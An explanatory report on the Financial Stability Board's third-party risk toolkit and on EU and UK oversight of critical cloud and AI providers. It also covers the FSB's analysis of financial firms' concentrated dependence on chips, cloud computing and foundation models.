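# The Financial Stability Board's third-party risk toolkit and financial firms' dependence on a few cloud and AI providers

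## What the toolkit is and what it counts as a critical service

Banks, insurers and asset managers depend on other companies for much of the work behind their services, from data storage to fraud detection. In December 2023 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, published a guide to managing that dependence, *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight*. The guide, which the FSB calls a toolkit, contains a shared vocabulary and separate sets of practices for financial institutions (regulated firms such as banks and insurers) and financial authorities (the public bodies that regulate or supervise them). The FSB has since applied the same vocabulary to the financial sector's reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and AI models.

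### The FSB and the origins of the toolkit

The FSB coordinates the work of national authorities and of the international bodies that write financial standards. According to its press release for the toolkit (FSB, 2023), its members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. It cannot make law. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) provides for decisions by consensus and "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Member jurisdictions do commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer reviews, so an FSB text can influence what they do without being legally binding. The toolkit is among the least demanding of these texts, as a collection of tools that authorities and institutions "may consider". A bank has to keep a register of its suppliers, for example, only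 if its own authority or national law requires one.

The work began with a discussion paper in November 2020. The FSB's announcement (2020) described three problems. First, institutions found it hard to negotiate and exercise rights to audit their suppliers, especially across borders. Second, they had trouble managing their suppliers' sub-contractors. Third, where many institutions bought critical services from one company, a breakdown there could create a single point of failure. The paper also records "considerable variance" in how authorities defined outsourcing and third-party relationships, where they defined them at all (quoted in Finextra). FIN's *FSB overview of responses to public consultation on outsourcing and third-party relationships* (2021) reports that the paper drew 39 responses and that respondents generally agreed with its account of the problems.

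In September 2021 an FSB committee decided to develop the toolkit. A survey in mid-2022 received 24 responses from financial authorities and standard-setting bodies and 17 from outside parties, including industry associations. The FSB published a consultation draft of *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023) on 22 June and the final text on 4 December.

The FSB wanted to reduce the differences in rules between countries and between financial sectors, to help institutions manage third-party risk better and authorities monitor it better, and to help authorities, institutions and providers coordinate. It thought this might also lower compliance costs.

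Earlier regulation dealt mainly with outsourcing, which the FSB defines as the recurrent or ongoing use of a provider for something the institution would otherwise do, or could reasonably do, itself. That definition leaves out some services that institutions depend on. For example, a bank may never have gathered social media data or written machine-learning libraries in-house, but its operations may suffer badly if it loses access to them. The FSB gives two reasons for widening the scope to all third-party service relationships. Institutions increasingly buy services they have never performed themselves, and authorities have turned their attention to operational resilience, the ability to keep critical operations going through a disruption.

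The FSB seeks "interoperable" regimes, which aim for comparable outcomes and avoid placing inconsistent demands on a firm that works in several countries. It does not ask for identical rules, because legal systems differ and a small insurer does not run the same risks as a global bank. Fragmented reporting rules can burden a firm while it is trying to fix an incident. The FSB cites a global bank that faced dozens of separate incident-reporting obligations with short deadlines. It also sees some merit in variety, since different but compatible approaches may strengthen resilience.

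### Third parties, nth parties and critical services

The FSB defines a third-party service relationship as a formal arrangement under which a provider supplies services, or parts of services, to a financial institution. A third-party service provider is an entity or individual that serves at least one institution under such an arrangement. An nth-party service provider is part of a third-party provider's supply chain and supports the eventual delivery of services to an institution. A third-party provider's direct sub-contractor is therefore a fourth party, and the chain can extend further.

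Suppose a bank rents software that checks payments against sanctions lists, and the software company runs it on a cloud company's servers. The software company is the bank's third-party provider, and the cloud company is an nth-party provider. If the bank also contracts directly with the cloud company to store customer records, the cloud company is both, and the FSB suggests institutions take such overlaps into account. Companies within an institution's own group also count as providers, though the FSB accepts lighter, proportionate treatment of them.

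The toolkit calls a service to a financial institution critical if its failure or disruption "could significantly impair" the institution's viability, its critical operations, or its compliance with key legal and regulatory obligations. The FSB takes its definition of critical operations from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks. These operations are the activities, processes and services, along with the assets supporting them, whose disruption would be material to the institution's continued operation or its role in the financial system. Key obligations are those the institution must keep meeting, fully and on time, even during a severe disruption. Whether a service is critical depends on how much harm its failure could do, not on how likely the failure is, so a provider that has never had a failure may still be supplying a critical service.

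The toolkit excludes financial services that institutions sell to one another or to their customers. A bank that lends to another bank, or holds its securities in custody, generally does not count as that bank's third-party provider. The FSB also excludes financial market infrastructure, such as the clearing houses and settlement systems that complete trades and payments, along with messaging and market-data services that financial authorities already oversee. It acknowledges that some of these "might be objectively critical" to the institutions relying on them, but leaves them out because more specific rules already apply and a second set might conflict with the first. Back-office and compliance services that support a financial transaction remain in scope, so the toolkit covers the sanctions software used for a payment but not the payment itself.

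### How an institution judges criticality

The FSB leaves the judgement mainly to the institution, as the party usually best placed to make it, although supervisors may review the result. It suggests four considerations:

- The importance of the service, whether financial, operational or strategic, including any critical operations and core business lines that rely on it.
- The tolerance for disruption of those operations. The institution normally sets this, but authorities or standard-setters sometimes do. International principles for market infrastructures, for example, call for systems that can resume within two hours.
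- The nature of the data the provider receives. Data may need extra protection because critical operations depend on them, because regulators require them or because they are confidential.
- Substitutability, or how readily the institution could replace the service. One with an easy replacement "may be less critical".

The FSB sets no weights or thresholds for these considerations, which affect one another. A replacement that takes three months to install is little help to a bank whose payments can stop for only two hours, so firms have to judge switching time against their tolerance for disruption. Microsoft (2023) added in its consultation response that substitutability depends on how complex the move is and whether the firm has the skills, resources and plans to carry it out.

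Two banks can classify the same sanctions software differently. A large bank sends thousands of payments an hour, cannot lawfully release them unchecked, and has no backup system. If the software fails, payments stop, so the service is plainly critical. A small bank using the same software sends ten cross-border payments a day, and two trained employees can check the names by hand. An outage would mean an afternoon of extra work for them, so the bank can classify the service as non-critical.

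Over the next three years the small bank takes on exporters as clients, its payments multiply, and the two employees move to other jobs. The service has become critical, though the contract hasn't changed. The FSB therefore suggests assessing criticality before signing and again at scheduled reviews. It also suggests reassessing when the institution plans to use the service differently or when something material happens to the service or provider, such as a merger. Scheduled reviews matter most in cases like this one, where no single event would have prompted a reassessment.

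AWS (2023), the response from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, similarly argued that a service is rarely critical in itself, because its importance depends largely on how the institution uses it. It added that data on critical services will be hard to harmonise across firms if criticality reflects each firm's use, controls and appetite for risk. The test's flexibility makes it fair to small banks, but also makes their answers harder to compare with those of large banks.

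### From selection to exit

Once the large bank classes the screening service as critical, the toolkit applies from before the contract begins until after it ends. The bank remains responsible throughout. The FSB states in the final text that an institution's board and senior management remain accountable to authorities and customers whatever the type of third-party relationship.

Before signing a contract, the bank does due diligence on the provider's technical record, finances, security controls, sub-contractors and locations. It also considers how it could leave the provider and how leaving would affect its operations. It should weigh the risk of not buying too, since an obsolete in-house system may be more dangerous than a new supplier. Certificates from recognised standards bodies save effort, but the FSB warns that they are often based on checklists and may not give enough assurance.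 For a closer look, several institutions can share the cost of a pooled audit.

The contract makes the bank's expectations of its supplier enforceable. It can set minimum uptime, a target time for restoring the service, a limit on how much recent data may be lost in a failure, and conditions for sub-contracting. It can also give the bank, and possibly its financial authority, rights of access, audit and information. Whether a bank obtains such terms depends partly on its bargaining power, and the FSB acknowledges that institutions sometimes negotiate from the weaker position. It suggests that clear supervisory expectations about contracts for critical services can partly correct this. A bank can cite those expectations when it negotiates with a supplier.

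The contract should also cover incident reporting, because a bank can hardly assess or report an outage that its provider has not disclosed. The parties can agree which incidents the provider must report, how to grade their severity, and when the first notice and later updates are due. The FSB favours reporting in phases because engineers seldom know the cause of a failure in its first hours, and having to give a complete account then would take them away from the repair.

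The bank records the relationship in a register of all its third-party services. An entry may describe the service, identify the provider by a standard code, state whether the service is critical and why, list key nth-party providers, and show who processes sensitive data and where. The register helps the bank see its dependencies. Authorities that collect registers from many institutions can use them to look for providers that much of the sector relies on.

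Supply-chain checks are the weakest step in the sequence, as the FSB acknowledges. The bank has no direct power to oversee the cloud company behind its screening software, and may learn little about it. Checking every supplier's suppliers would be impractical, so the FSB focuses on key nth-party providers and on how the third party manages its own supply chain. The bank can ask for up-to-date information on important dependencies, such as a list of software components, and for notice before the provider changes a key sub-contractor.

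A continuity plan is for keeping payments moving while the service is down, and the bank should test it regularly against severe but plausible scenarios. For data and infrastructure, the options include using several data centres, having a back-up provider, or being able to bring the work back onto the bank's own machines, each with its own costs and complications. An exit plan is for ending the relationship with the provider, whether through an ordinary migration or because the provider has broken the contract or let its service decline. It needs an agreed transition period and the return of data in a usable format. The FSB considers exit an unlikely remedy for a short, severe outage. It also accepts that for some critical services a quick exit may not be feasible without undue cost or risk, which leaves the bank's safety dependent largely on the resilience of its existing service.

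### What respondents objected to, and what changed

The FSB received 26 responses to its consultation, according to its overview, *Enhancing Third-Party Management and Oversight* (2023): 12 from trade associations of financial institutions, five from institutions, four from third-party providers and five from others. Most respondents largely approved of the definitions. Microsoft and AWS supported the general approach but raised detailed objections. Both have a commercial interest in light obligations, but they also know from experience what a provider can do for one customer without harming the rest. Between June and December, the FSB made concessions mainly on tools that looked hard to implement, and far fewer on the breadth of its terms.

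The June draft defined a critical service without saying who received it. AWS pointed out that a reader could include the services a bank provides to its own customers, so the FSB added the words "provided to a financial institution". Some respondents also wanted the FSB to drop legal and regulatory obligations from the definition, which they considered too broad. The FSB kept them but added a note explaining which obligations are "key". It also removed branches from the definition of intra-group providers, because a branch is not a separate legal entity from its head office.

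Microsoft asked the FSB to narrow its definitions further. It called the term "nth-party service provider" too broad and wanted several definitions, including that of a third-party service relationship, to cover only critical services. It also proposed defining "failure" and "disruption" as a significant and prolonged interruption. The FSB adopted none of these changes. It thought narrower definitions of several concepts would have left regulators less freedom to tailor their approach to their own jurisdictions. The small bank's software suggests another reason for keeping the wide scope, because a register limited to critical services would have omitted it during the years when it was becoming critical.

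Supply chains drew some of the most comment. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) wanted attention limited to material sub-contractors. AWS saw no agreement on what makes an nth party "essential", and Microsoft found no meaningful limit on which ones were "key". The final text describes key nth-party providers as those that are critical to delivering a critical service or can access an institution's sensitive or confidential information. This is clearer than the draft, but someone must still decide which suppliers are critical to delivery, and the third-party provider often holds the information needed to decide. The FSB also deleted a proposed risk rating of providers' supply chains, after all but one of the respondents who addressed the idea of a supply-chain risk register rejected it.

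Two further changes reflect the way cloud companies serve many customers from shared systems. The FSB's draft had suggested that institutions obtain rights to "consent, or object" to the sub-contracting of parts of a critical service. Microsoft replied that this would let any customer veto suppliers that serve all the others, and that a customer facing a serious risk it could not reduce should instead be able to terminate its contract. The final text refers only to contractual rights regarding sub-contracting, "where appropriate and feasible". The FSB attached the same qualification to joint continuity tests. Microsoft had explained that shutting down a data centre for one bank's test would cut off other customers who run everything in a single region. This is a persuasive argument against that kind of test, but it does not rule out exercises that leave the shared systems running.

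Other requests had no visible effect. AWS had cautioned against expecting providers to know the financial industry, since it offers the same services to every sector, but the FSB kept familiarity with financial services on the due-diligence list. Microsoft had said that helping a customer exit, beyond providing its standard tools, might require a separate paid contract, but the FSB did not change its sentence about "all reasonable assistance". The Investment Company Institute (ICI, 2023), a trade association for investment funds, wanted an explicit statement that the toolkit was an optional reference resource. The introduction to the final text keeps the draft's milder wording, that authorities and institutions "may consider" the tools.

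Respondents disagreed most widely over whether providers should report incidents directly to financial authorities, and a majority opposed it. AWS argued that a bank understands how an outage affects its business better than its supplier does, and Microsoft warned of a new and fragmented reporting regime. Their argument is strongest for an incident at one bank. When a provider fails many banks at once, it may be the first to know how many customers are affected, because each bank sees only its own outage. The FSB kept direct reporting as an option that authorities might encourage, and suggested that they could limit it to incidents that might affect financial stability. It also kept a proposal, which Microsoft had asked it to reconsider, for providers to give authorities access to service dashboards that are the same as or similar to those their financial customers use.

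## When concentration becomes a risk to the financial system

A bank's register shows how much of its own work depends on one supplier, but not how many other banks depend on the same supplier. The FSB therefore leaves each institution to manage concentration in its own purchases and gives financial authorities separate criteria and tools for finding suppliers whose failure could harm the whole sector.

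### Concentration inside one institution

The FSB names three sources of concentration within an institution. The institution may buy many services from one provider or from several closely connected ones. It may buy several critical services from one provider, which some authorities and firms call aggregation. Or it may rely heavily on one country or region, such as an offshoring hub, even when the companies there are unrelated.

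Counting services gives only a rough measure of the danger, because one critical service can matter more to one institution than three do to another. Losing non-critical services can also add to the harm. Suppose a large bank keeps its sanctions screening, customer records and staff email with one cloud company. The bank could manage without email for a day, but if it lost all three at once, staff would struggle to coordinate the repair.

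Institutions often choose to concentrate their purchases with one provider. Their staff may already know its systems, and one set of controls is easier to run than several. The FSB accepts that this can make an institution more resilient, and that a bank may reasonably judge a market-leading provider safer than its own infrastructure or a mix of suppliers.

Most of the FSB's remedies therefore let the institution keep its provider. The institution can monitor the provider more closely, trace shared suppliers further down the supply chain, record how replaceable each service is, and include the provider in continuity tests. It can also ask the provider to run a service from several regions, or from several availability zones (separate groups of data centres within a region). More expensive options include arranging a back-up provider or an in-house fallback, and using different providers for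 different critical services. The FSB recommends these only "where appropriate and feasible", and warns that using several vendors has its own drawbacks and risks.

Splitting services between two providers reduces a bank's chance of losing everything at once, but it can make payments less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that every provider is down 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, and that a payment requires both a screening service and an account ledger. If one provider runs both and they always fail together, payments stop for about nine hours a year. If the bank splits them between two providers that fail independently, either failure stops payments, and the expected downtime nearly doubles to about 17.5 hours.

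With a true back-up, each provider could run both services and the bank could switch instantly. Payments would then stop only when both providers were down, which would be about 30 seconds a year. Real back-ups fall well short of this because the two providers may share software or networks, and switching takes time and practice.

### Concentration across the sector

When many financial institutions share a provider, its failure will probably do more damage. To judge how much more, an authority has to consider how critical the service is, how easily the institutions could replace it, and how important they are to the financial system. According to the FSB, market concentration does not automatically create systemic risk, and it can even strengthen the sector if the dominant provider is more resilient than the alternatives.

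The FSB uses "substitutability" here to mean institutions' ability to replace a critical service at reasonable cost, in good time and without undue risk. The clients' importance matters because trouble at a very large bank spreads to others, while a small bank may be able to close for a day with little effect on anyone but its customers.

A hypothetical country has 100 banks and 10 million payments a day. Provider A sells software that turns scanned forms into text. Provider B processes payments, and its clients include the country's two largest banks.

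| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Banks served | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Daily payments that depend on it | None | 5.5 million |
| Workaround during an outage | Staff type in the forms | None |
| Time for a bank to replace it | Two days | One year |

An authority that ranked the two providers by market share would focus on A, although B's failure would disrupt the financial system more. If both failed, A would have far more customers in difficulty, but within two days they would have new software and a backlog of typing. B's failure would hold up 5.5 million payments a day. Employers would be unable to pay wages, and the 70 banks that never dealt with B would not receive money they were expecting. If B went out of business, its clients would need a year to move to another provider.

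The table leaves out how quickly each provider can recover. If B can restart from a second site in ten minutes, its failure may do little harm, even if its clients would need a long time to switch providers. The FSB lists recoverability alongside substitutability, and a service that is hard to both restore and replace deserves the most concern.

Provider A may also be harder to replace than it looks. One bank can switch in two days because A's rivals have room for one more customer. If 80 banks leave together, rivals that now serve 20 banks must suddenly serve 100. When a single bank assesses substitutability, it has little reason to consider how many others would be switching at the same time, so the authority has to.

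Shared suppliers can also hide concentration. If three payment companies each have 10% of the market and all run on the same cloud, one cloud failure could stop 30% of the market, but a table of direct contracts would show only three modest shares. The FSB suggests that authorities look for common infrastructure of this kind, while accepting that much of a provider's supply chain will be irrelevant. It also suggests that they consider a provider's finances as well as its technology, and reassess a dependency as services become easier or harder to replace. Some dependencies may need no extra financial oversight. Banks cannot work without electricity, for example, but energy regulators may already manage that risk.

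### Two outages as tests

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran important services at large organisations. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to banks among the 500 largest US companies at about $1.15 billion.

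Counting machines would have missed the danger, just as counting customers does with Provider B. The outage also shows that substitutability is limited as a test. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. A bank that morning needed machines it could restore quickly, or others that did not run the same software, and a contract with a rival security company would have been little use.

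The second case involved cloud computing. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions an outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. The fault began on 20 October in Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in northern Virginia, and some Lloyds Bank customers in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts. The case meets several of the FSB's criteria, because many clients, some of them systemically important, relied on one provider and had no quick way to move elsewhere. It also shows why the list for individual institutions should include exposure to a region, since a bank's services can depend on data centres on another continent from its customers.

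Most services recovered within a day, which limited the harm. To judge how close the outage came to threatening financial stability, an authority would need to know, beyond the number of affected firms, which operations stopped at which institutions, for how long, and whether any institution missed a deadline for settling payments.

Statistics on the share of incidents caused by suppliers have a similar limitation, because a hundred small failures at a hundred suppliers would produce the same percentage as one failure that hit a hundred banks together. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) takes its figure from the first annual incident report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for information and communication technology (ICT) in finance. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*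 (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower share, about one in five, for cyber incidents affecting euro area banks. The two figures cover different kinds of incident, but both suggest that suppliers are a common source of trouble.

### Why a dependency needs an authority to make it systemic

The FSB defines a third-party dependency as systemic when a relevant financial authority has identified that its disruption could affect financial stability. Taken literally, this means that dependence on a supplier whose failure could halt half a country's payments is not systemic until an authority has identified the risk.

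There is a practical case for this wording, since an authority can combine information that no single bank or provider has. Being named systemic may also bring extra obligations, so it makes sense for an accountable public body to decide. The drawback is that the definition reflects what authorities know as well as what the sector depends on, so a short list of systemic dependencies may mean either that few exist or that nobody has collected the data.

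The UK's experience shows how long the process can take. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, has monitored reliance on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and detailed rules came into force on 1 January 2025. As the regime's first anniversary approached, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that the Treasury had still not designated any providers to which the rules would apply, despite warnings from lawmakers.

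Neither the EU nor the UK had designated AWS when it failed in October 2025, but this did not make British banks any less dependent on it. The UK committee had arguably satisfied the FSB's definition four years earlier, at least for cloud services in general, since the definition requires only that an authority identify the risk. Designation is a further legal step that can come years later.

### Tools and three ways to apply them

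Authorities need comparable data to find these dependencies. They can pool the registers that institutions keep, and ask institutions to report when they sign, change or end a contract for a critical service. Where registers are missing or unreliable, the FSB suggests other sources, such as the maps of critical operations that some banks draw up under Basel Committee principles, or banks' wind-down plans. Consistent formats would help authorities compare results, and international banks would not have to keep several versions of one register, although the FSB doubts that full global alignment is possible.

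During an outage, incident notices matter more than registers. The FSB suggests that a provider reporting directly to an authority could estimate the outage's scale from the number of financial clients affected and the expected recovery time. The authority may need this estimate quickly if it has to decide whether to lend to institutions that are short of cash.

Sector-wide exercises let banks, authorities and providers rehearse a shared failure. They can expose problems that no bank would find alone, such as ten banks planning to move to the same back-up provider. Several countries also have standing groups, such as the UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group and Italy's CERTFin, that coordinate the response to real incidents. Because the large providers work across borders, the FSB encourages authorities in different countries to share information and test resilience together.

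Authorities can apply these tools in three ways. Take a cloud company's participation in a sector exercise:

- Voluntary collaboration: the authority invites the company, which can refuse. This needs no new law and can start at once.
- Requirements on institutions: the authority expects banks to secure the company's participation through their contracts. The result depends on how much bargaining power the banks have.
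- Direct requirements on the provider: the authority requires the company itself to take part. This avoids the bargaining problem but needs legal powers that many authorities lack.

The FSB expresses no preference among them, and they can be used together. In the EU, for example, authorities oversee some technology companies directly but still work through institutions for other services. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued on 18 September 2026 for institutions' use of suppliers outside ICT.

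### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate critical ICT providers. They began by collecting institutions' registers of ICT contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). *DORA* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists four legal criteria that closely follow the FSB's reasoning: the potential effect of a large failure, the systemic importance of the clients, their reliance on the provider for critical functions, and the difficulty of replacing it. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that a provider has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final. Financial firms that supply ICT to other financial firms are exempt,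 as are providers that serve only their own group.

In the UK, the Treasury, a government department, decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. It usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, it can also act without one and can later remove a designation. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole process at about six months. The regime covers technology "and other service providers", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), so it can include suppliers outside DORA's scope.

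The EU and British regimes also give regulators different powers. Under DORA, a lead overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in specified circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). British regulators can make and enforce rules specifically for designated providers, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. However, their oversight covers only a provider's systemic services to the financial sector. Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

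It is too early to know how well either regime works. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU authorities would have over American cloud providers, even where they had designated a European subsidiary. The October 2025 outage lends some support to those doubts, since the equipment that failed was in Virginia. UK and EU authorities have at least signed a memorandum agreeing to cooperate (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). In November 2026, UK regulators were still asking how they should recover the cost of oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

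### Who is on the lists

The European authorities designated 19 providers on 18 November 2025. They include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services.

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury named Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, better known as an asset manager, also supplies other institutions with Aladdin, a platform for managing investments. The law sets no maximum number of designations, but the Treasury told a parliamentary committee that it expected to name "only a small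 number" (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*).

The EU and UK lists overlap, but IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services are on the EU's list and not among the UK's nine. A company can therefore be designated critical in the EU but not in the UK, even if it sells the same product in both. The difference may shrink as the UK adds providers, but some of it may last because the two financial sectors buy different services and the two laws differ in scope.

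By early December 2026, neither the EU's list nor the UK's included a company whose main business is developing AI models. Business Quarter confirms that the EU's list leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but they are listed through companies that sell cloud services. UK oversight covers only systemic services, so Google Cloud's designation does not by itself show that regulators oversee the models it sells.

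This may change. British members of parliament have asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). European officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, Business Quarter reported. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also covered the conference.

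To conclude under the FSB's criteria that an AI developer poses a risk to the financial system, an authority would need evidence that important institutions rely on its models for critical operations and could not switch quickly. Wide use by banks would not be enough. Authorities may find this evidence hard to gather from registers of direct contracts, because banks often use a model through another company's software, which makes the developer an nth-party provider.

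## How the 2024 report applied these ideas to chips, cloud and AI models

Eleven months after publishing the toolkit, the Financial Stability Board applied its ideas to AI in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes four main ways in which AI could add to systemic risk: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together because firms use similar models, cyber attacks, and models that firms cannot properly check. Its argument about suppliers uses the toolkit's terms and reaches a conditional conclusion.

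### The argument and its condition

The first premise is that using AI creates dependencies. A bank that builds or adapts AI models needs specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. It can buy these or rent them from a cloud company. It will probably also use a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses), because training one from scratch costs too much for most firms that don't specialise in it. Some institutions avoid some of these dependencies. One large institution told the FSB that it runs small language models on its own GPUs, but it still needs a chip supplier.

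The second premise is that a few companies dominate the markets for chips and cloud computing. Some companies also supply several layers of the supply chain. The supply of financial data, a common input to predictive models, has become more concentrated too as large providers have bought smaller ones. The FSB thinks some concentration is difficult to avoid because these businesses' costs per customer tend to fall as they grow.

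Whether these two premises amount to a systemic risk also depends on how widely institutions use AI, whether their critical operations rely on it, and how easily they could replace it. The FSB could not answer these questions in 2024. Lenders were using AI in credit decisions and insurers in processing claims, but the available data did not show whether the work depended on AI or was only supplemented by it. If a lender's staff can go back to an older scoring method when the AI fails, the lender may lose only some speed and accuracy.

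AI can also matter to a critical operation without being part of it. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of tools that write code, which engineers could soon use to maintain payment and core banking software. An outage at the tool's provider would not stop payments, but it could delay repairs to the software. If many banks used the same tool, a common error in its code could end up in all of their systems.

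The Financial Stability Board's follow-up report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), keeps the same conditions but changes the definition of a systemic dependency. Under the toolkit, a dependency is systemic only once an authority has identified the risk. The 2025 glossary drops that requirement and defines a dependency as systemic if a provider's failure could significantly impair several institutions' ability to deliver critical services. Under this wording, dependence on an AI developer could be systemic before any authority had noticed it. The FSB does not explain the change, so it may not have meant to revise the toolkit.

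### Which way the model market could go

The 2024 report lists five factors that could concentrate the market for large language models and other generative AI, which produces text, images or code:

- Training is expensive and complex, and customers who have designed their systems around one model may find it costly to switch.
- A shortage of GPUs favours the companies that already have them.
- Large technology companies invest in leading AI developers. This has helped new developers compete but ties them to established firms.
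- Vertically integrated companies can supply the model together with the cloud and chips that it needs.
- Customers may prefer one general model that handles text, images and sound to several specialised ones, and few companies can afford to build such a model.

Four developments could instead reduce concentration. Open models, which anyone can download, may keep improving. More chipmakers may enter the market and bring GPU prices down. Customers may prefer models built for a single task or field, which smaller companies can afford to make. Researchers may also find designs that are cheaper to train. The computing power needed by the transformer, the design behind most language models, grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computing power needed. The FSB cites an alternative design that needs only twice as much when the length doubles.

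The FSB does not say which factors will prevail. Some contradict each other, for example on whether chips will stay scarce or whether customers will want general or specialised models.

An annex compares three sources of concentration in the AI supply chain as they stood in 2024. The Financial Stability Board considered hardware the largest, because a few firms dominated both the design and the manufacture of GPUs. It considered model training the most competitive, with several firms producing competitive models. The third source was cloud computing. Institutions were likely to use models through the cloud because it also supplied the computing power and let them use some leading closed models without sending queries directly to the developer, and because many already had procedures for checking cloud security.

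Elsewhere the same report calls concentration among model providers "a significant and growing concern". The two statements are compatible, because a market can be more competitive than its neighbours while becoming less competitive over time. The number of sellers is also a poor guide to how easily one customer can switch. A bank may have five good models available, but if it has spent a year testing one and writing instructions for it, it cannot quickly move to another.

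### One application, traced to the chips

Suppose the large bank from the earlier examples adds an AI tool to its sanctions screening. The screening software holds any payment where a name resembles one on a sanctions list, and most of these matches are false. The new tool reads each alert and releases payments that were obviously held by mistake. The bank buys the tool from a software vendor, which pays a developer for access to a language model that runs on a cloud company's machines.

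The bank has a contract only with the vendor, so the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker are all nth-party providers. The table follows the five layers in the 2025 report, and its third column gives the FSB's view of each market. The last column is an inference from how the bank uses each layer, because the FSB does not compare how quickly a failure in each layer would reach a bank.

| Layer | In the bank's tool | Market in 2025, according to the FSB | Likely effect if supply stopped |
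|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The vendor's alert-review software | Varies by type of application | Review stops at once |
| Foundation model | The developer's language model | Tends towards concentration, though open models lower some barriers | Review stops at once |
| Training data | The text used to build the model | Favours companies with many users, who generate more data | The current model still works, but later versions may suffer |
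| Cloud computing | The machines running the model | Significantly concentrated among a few global companies | Review stops at once |
| Chips | The processors in those machines | The most concentrated layer | Installed chips keep running, but expansion slows |

To protect the bank, the vendor adds a second model from a rival developer and runs it on the same cloud. The tool can then switch to the second model if the first developer withdraws its model or has a technical failure, but it loses both models if the cloud fails.

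To illustrate how much this matters, suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time and each cloud 0.1% of the time, failures are independent, and switching is instant.

- One model on one cloud would be down for about 96 hours a year.
- Two models on the same cloud would be down for about 9.6 hours, nearly all of it because of the cloud. A third model would save less than an hour more.
- Two models on separate clouds would be down for about one hour.

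The second model is therefore well worth having, but both models would still fail if the cloud did. The bank may not know this, because a list of the vendor's models would show two unrelated developers, so it has to ask where each model runs. Vertical integration can hide a similar problem. If the cloud company also developed the second model, the vendor could lose both its back-up and its machines in a dispute with that company.

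The two separate clouds may still depend on the same chip manufacturer. A cloud outage stops the tool within seconds, whereas a chip shortage leaves existing machines working and mainly limits how much computing capacity the bank, the vendor or the cloud company can add. The bank might have to postpone extending the tool to other payments, or pay more for it.

A defect in a widely used chip could still force many operators to slow or stop their machines at the same time, and a cloud company might ration capacity among existing customers during a long shortage. But although the FSB ranks hardware as the most concentrated layer, it is not necessarily the most likely cause of a sudden stoppage. For a bank planning for the next day's payments, the cloud and the model deserve more attention than the hardware.

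### Many firms making the same mistake

A model can also cause widespread harm without an outage. Suppose forty banks use the same model to assess business loans, and it underestimates the risk of lending to companies that depend on a single large customer. Every system is running, so nobody reports an incident. The banks all lend too much to these companies and take losses at the same time.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) treats this separately, as market correlation. It is concerned about trading and insurance pricing as well as lending. If firms share models and data, a shock could affect that part of the financial sector "as if it were a single institution". The FSB expects little effect where firms use language models mainly to draft documents or find information, but a much larger effect if firms rely on the models for investment strategies and risk management.

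Supplier concentration can contribute to correlation by leaving firms with few models to choose from. Firms may also copy each other's choices. A model may improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users. Developers may also not disclose their training data, so two firms can rely on the same sources without knowing it.

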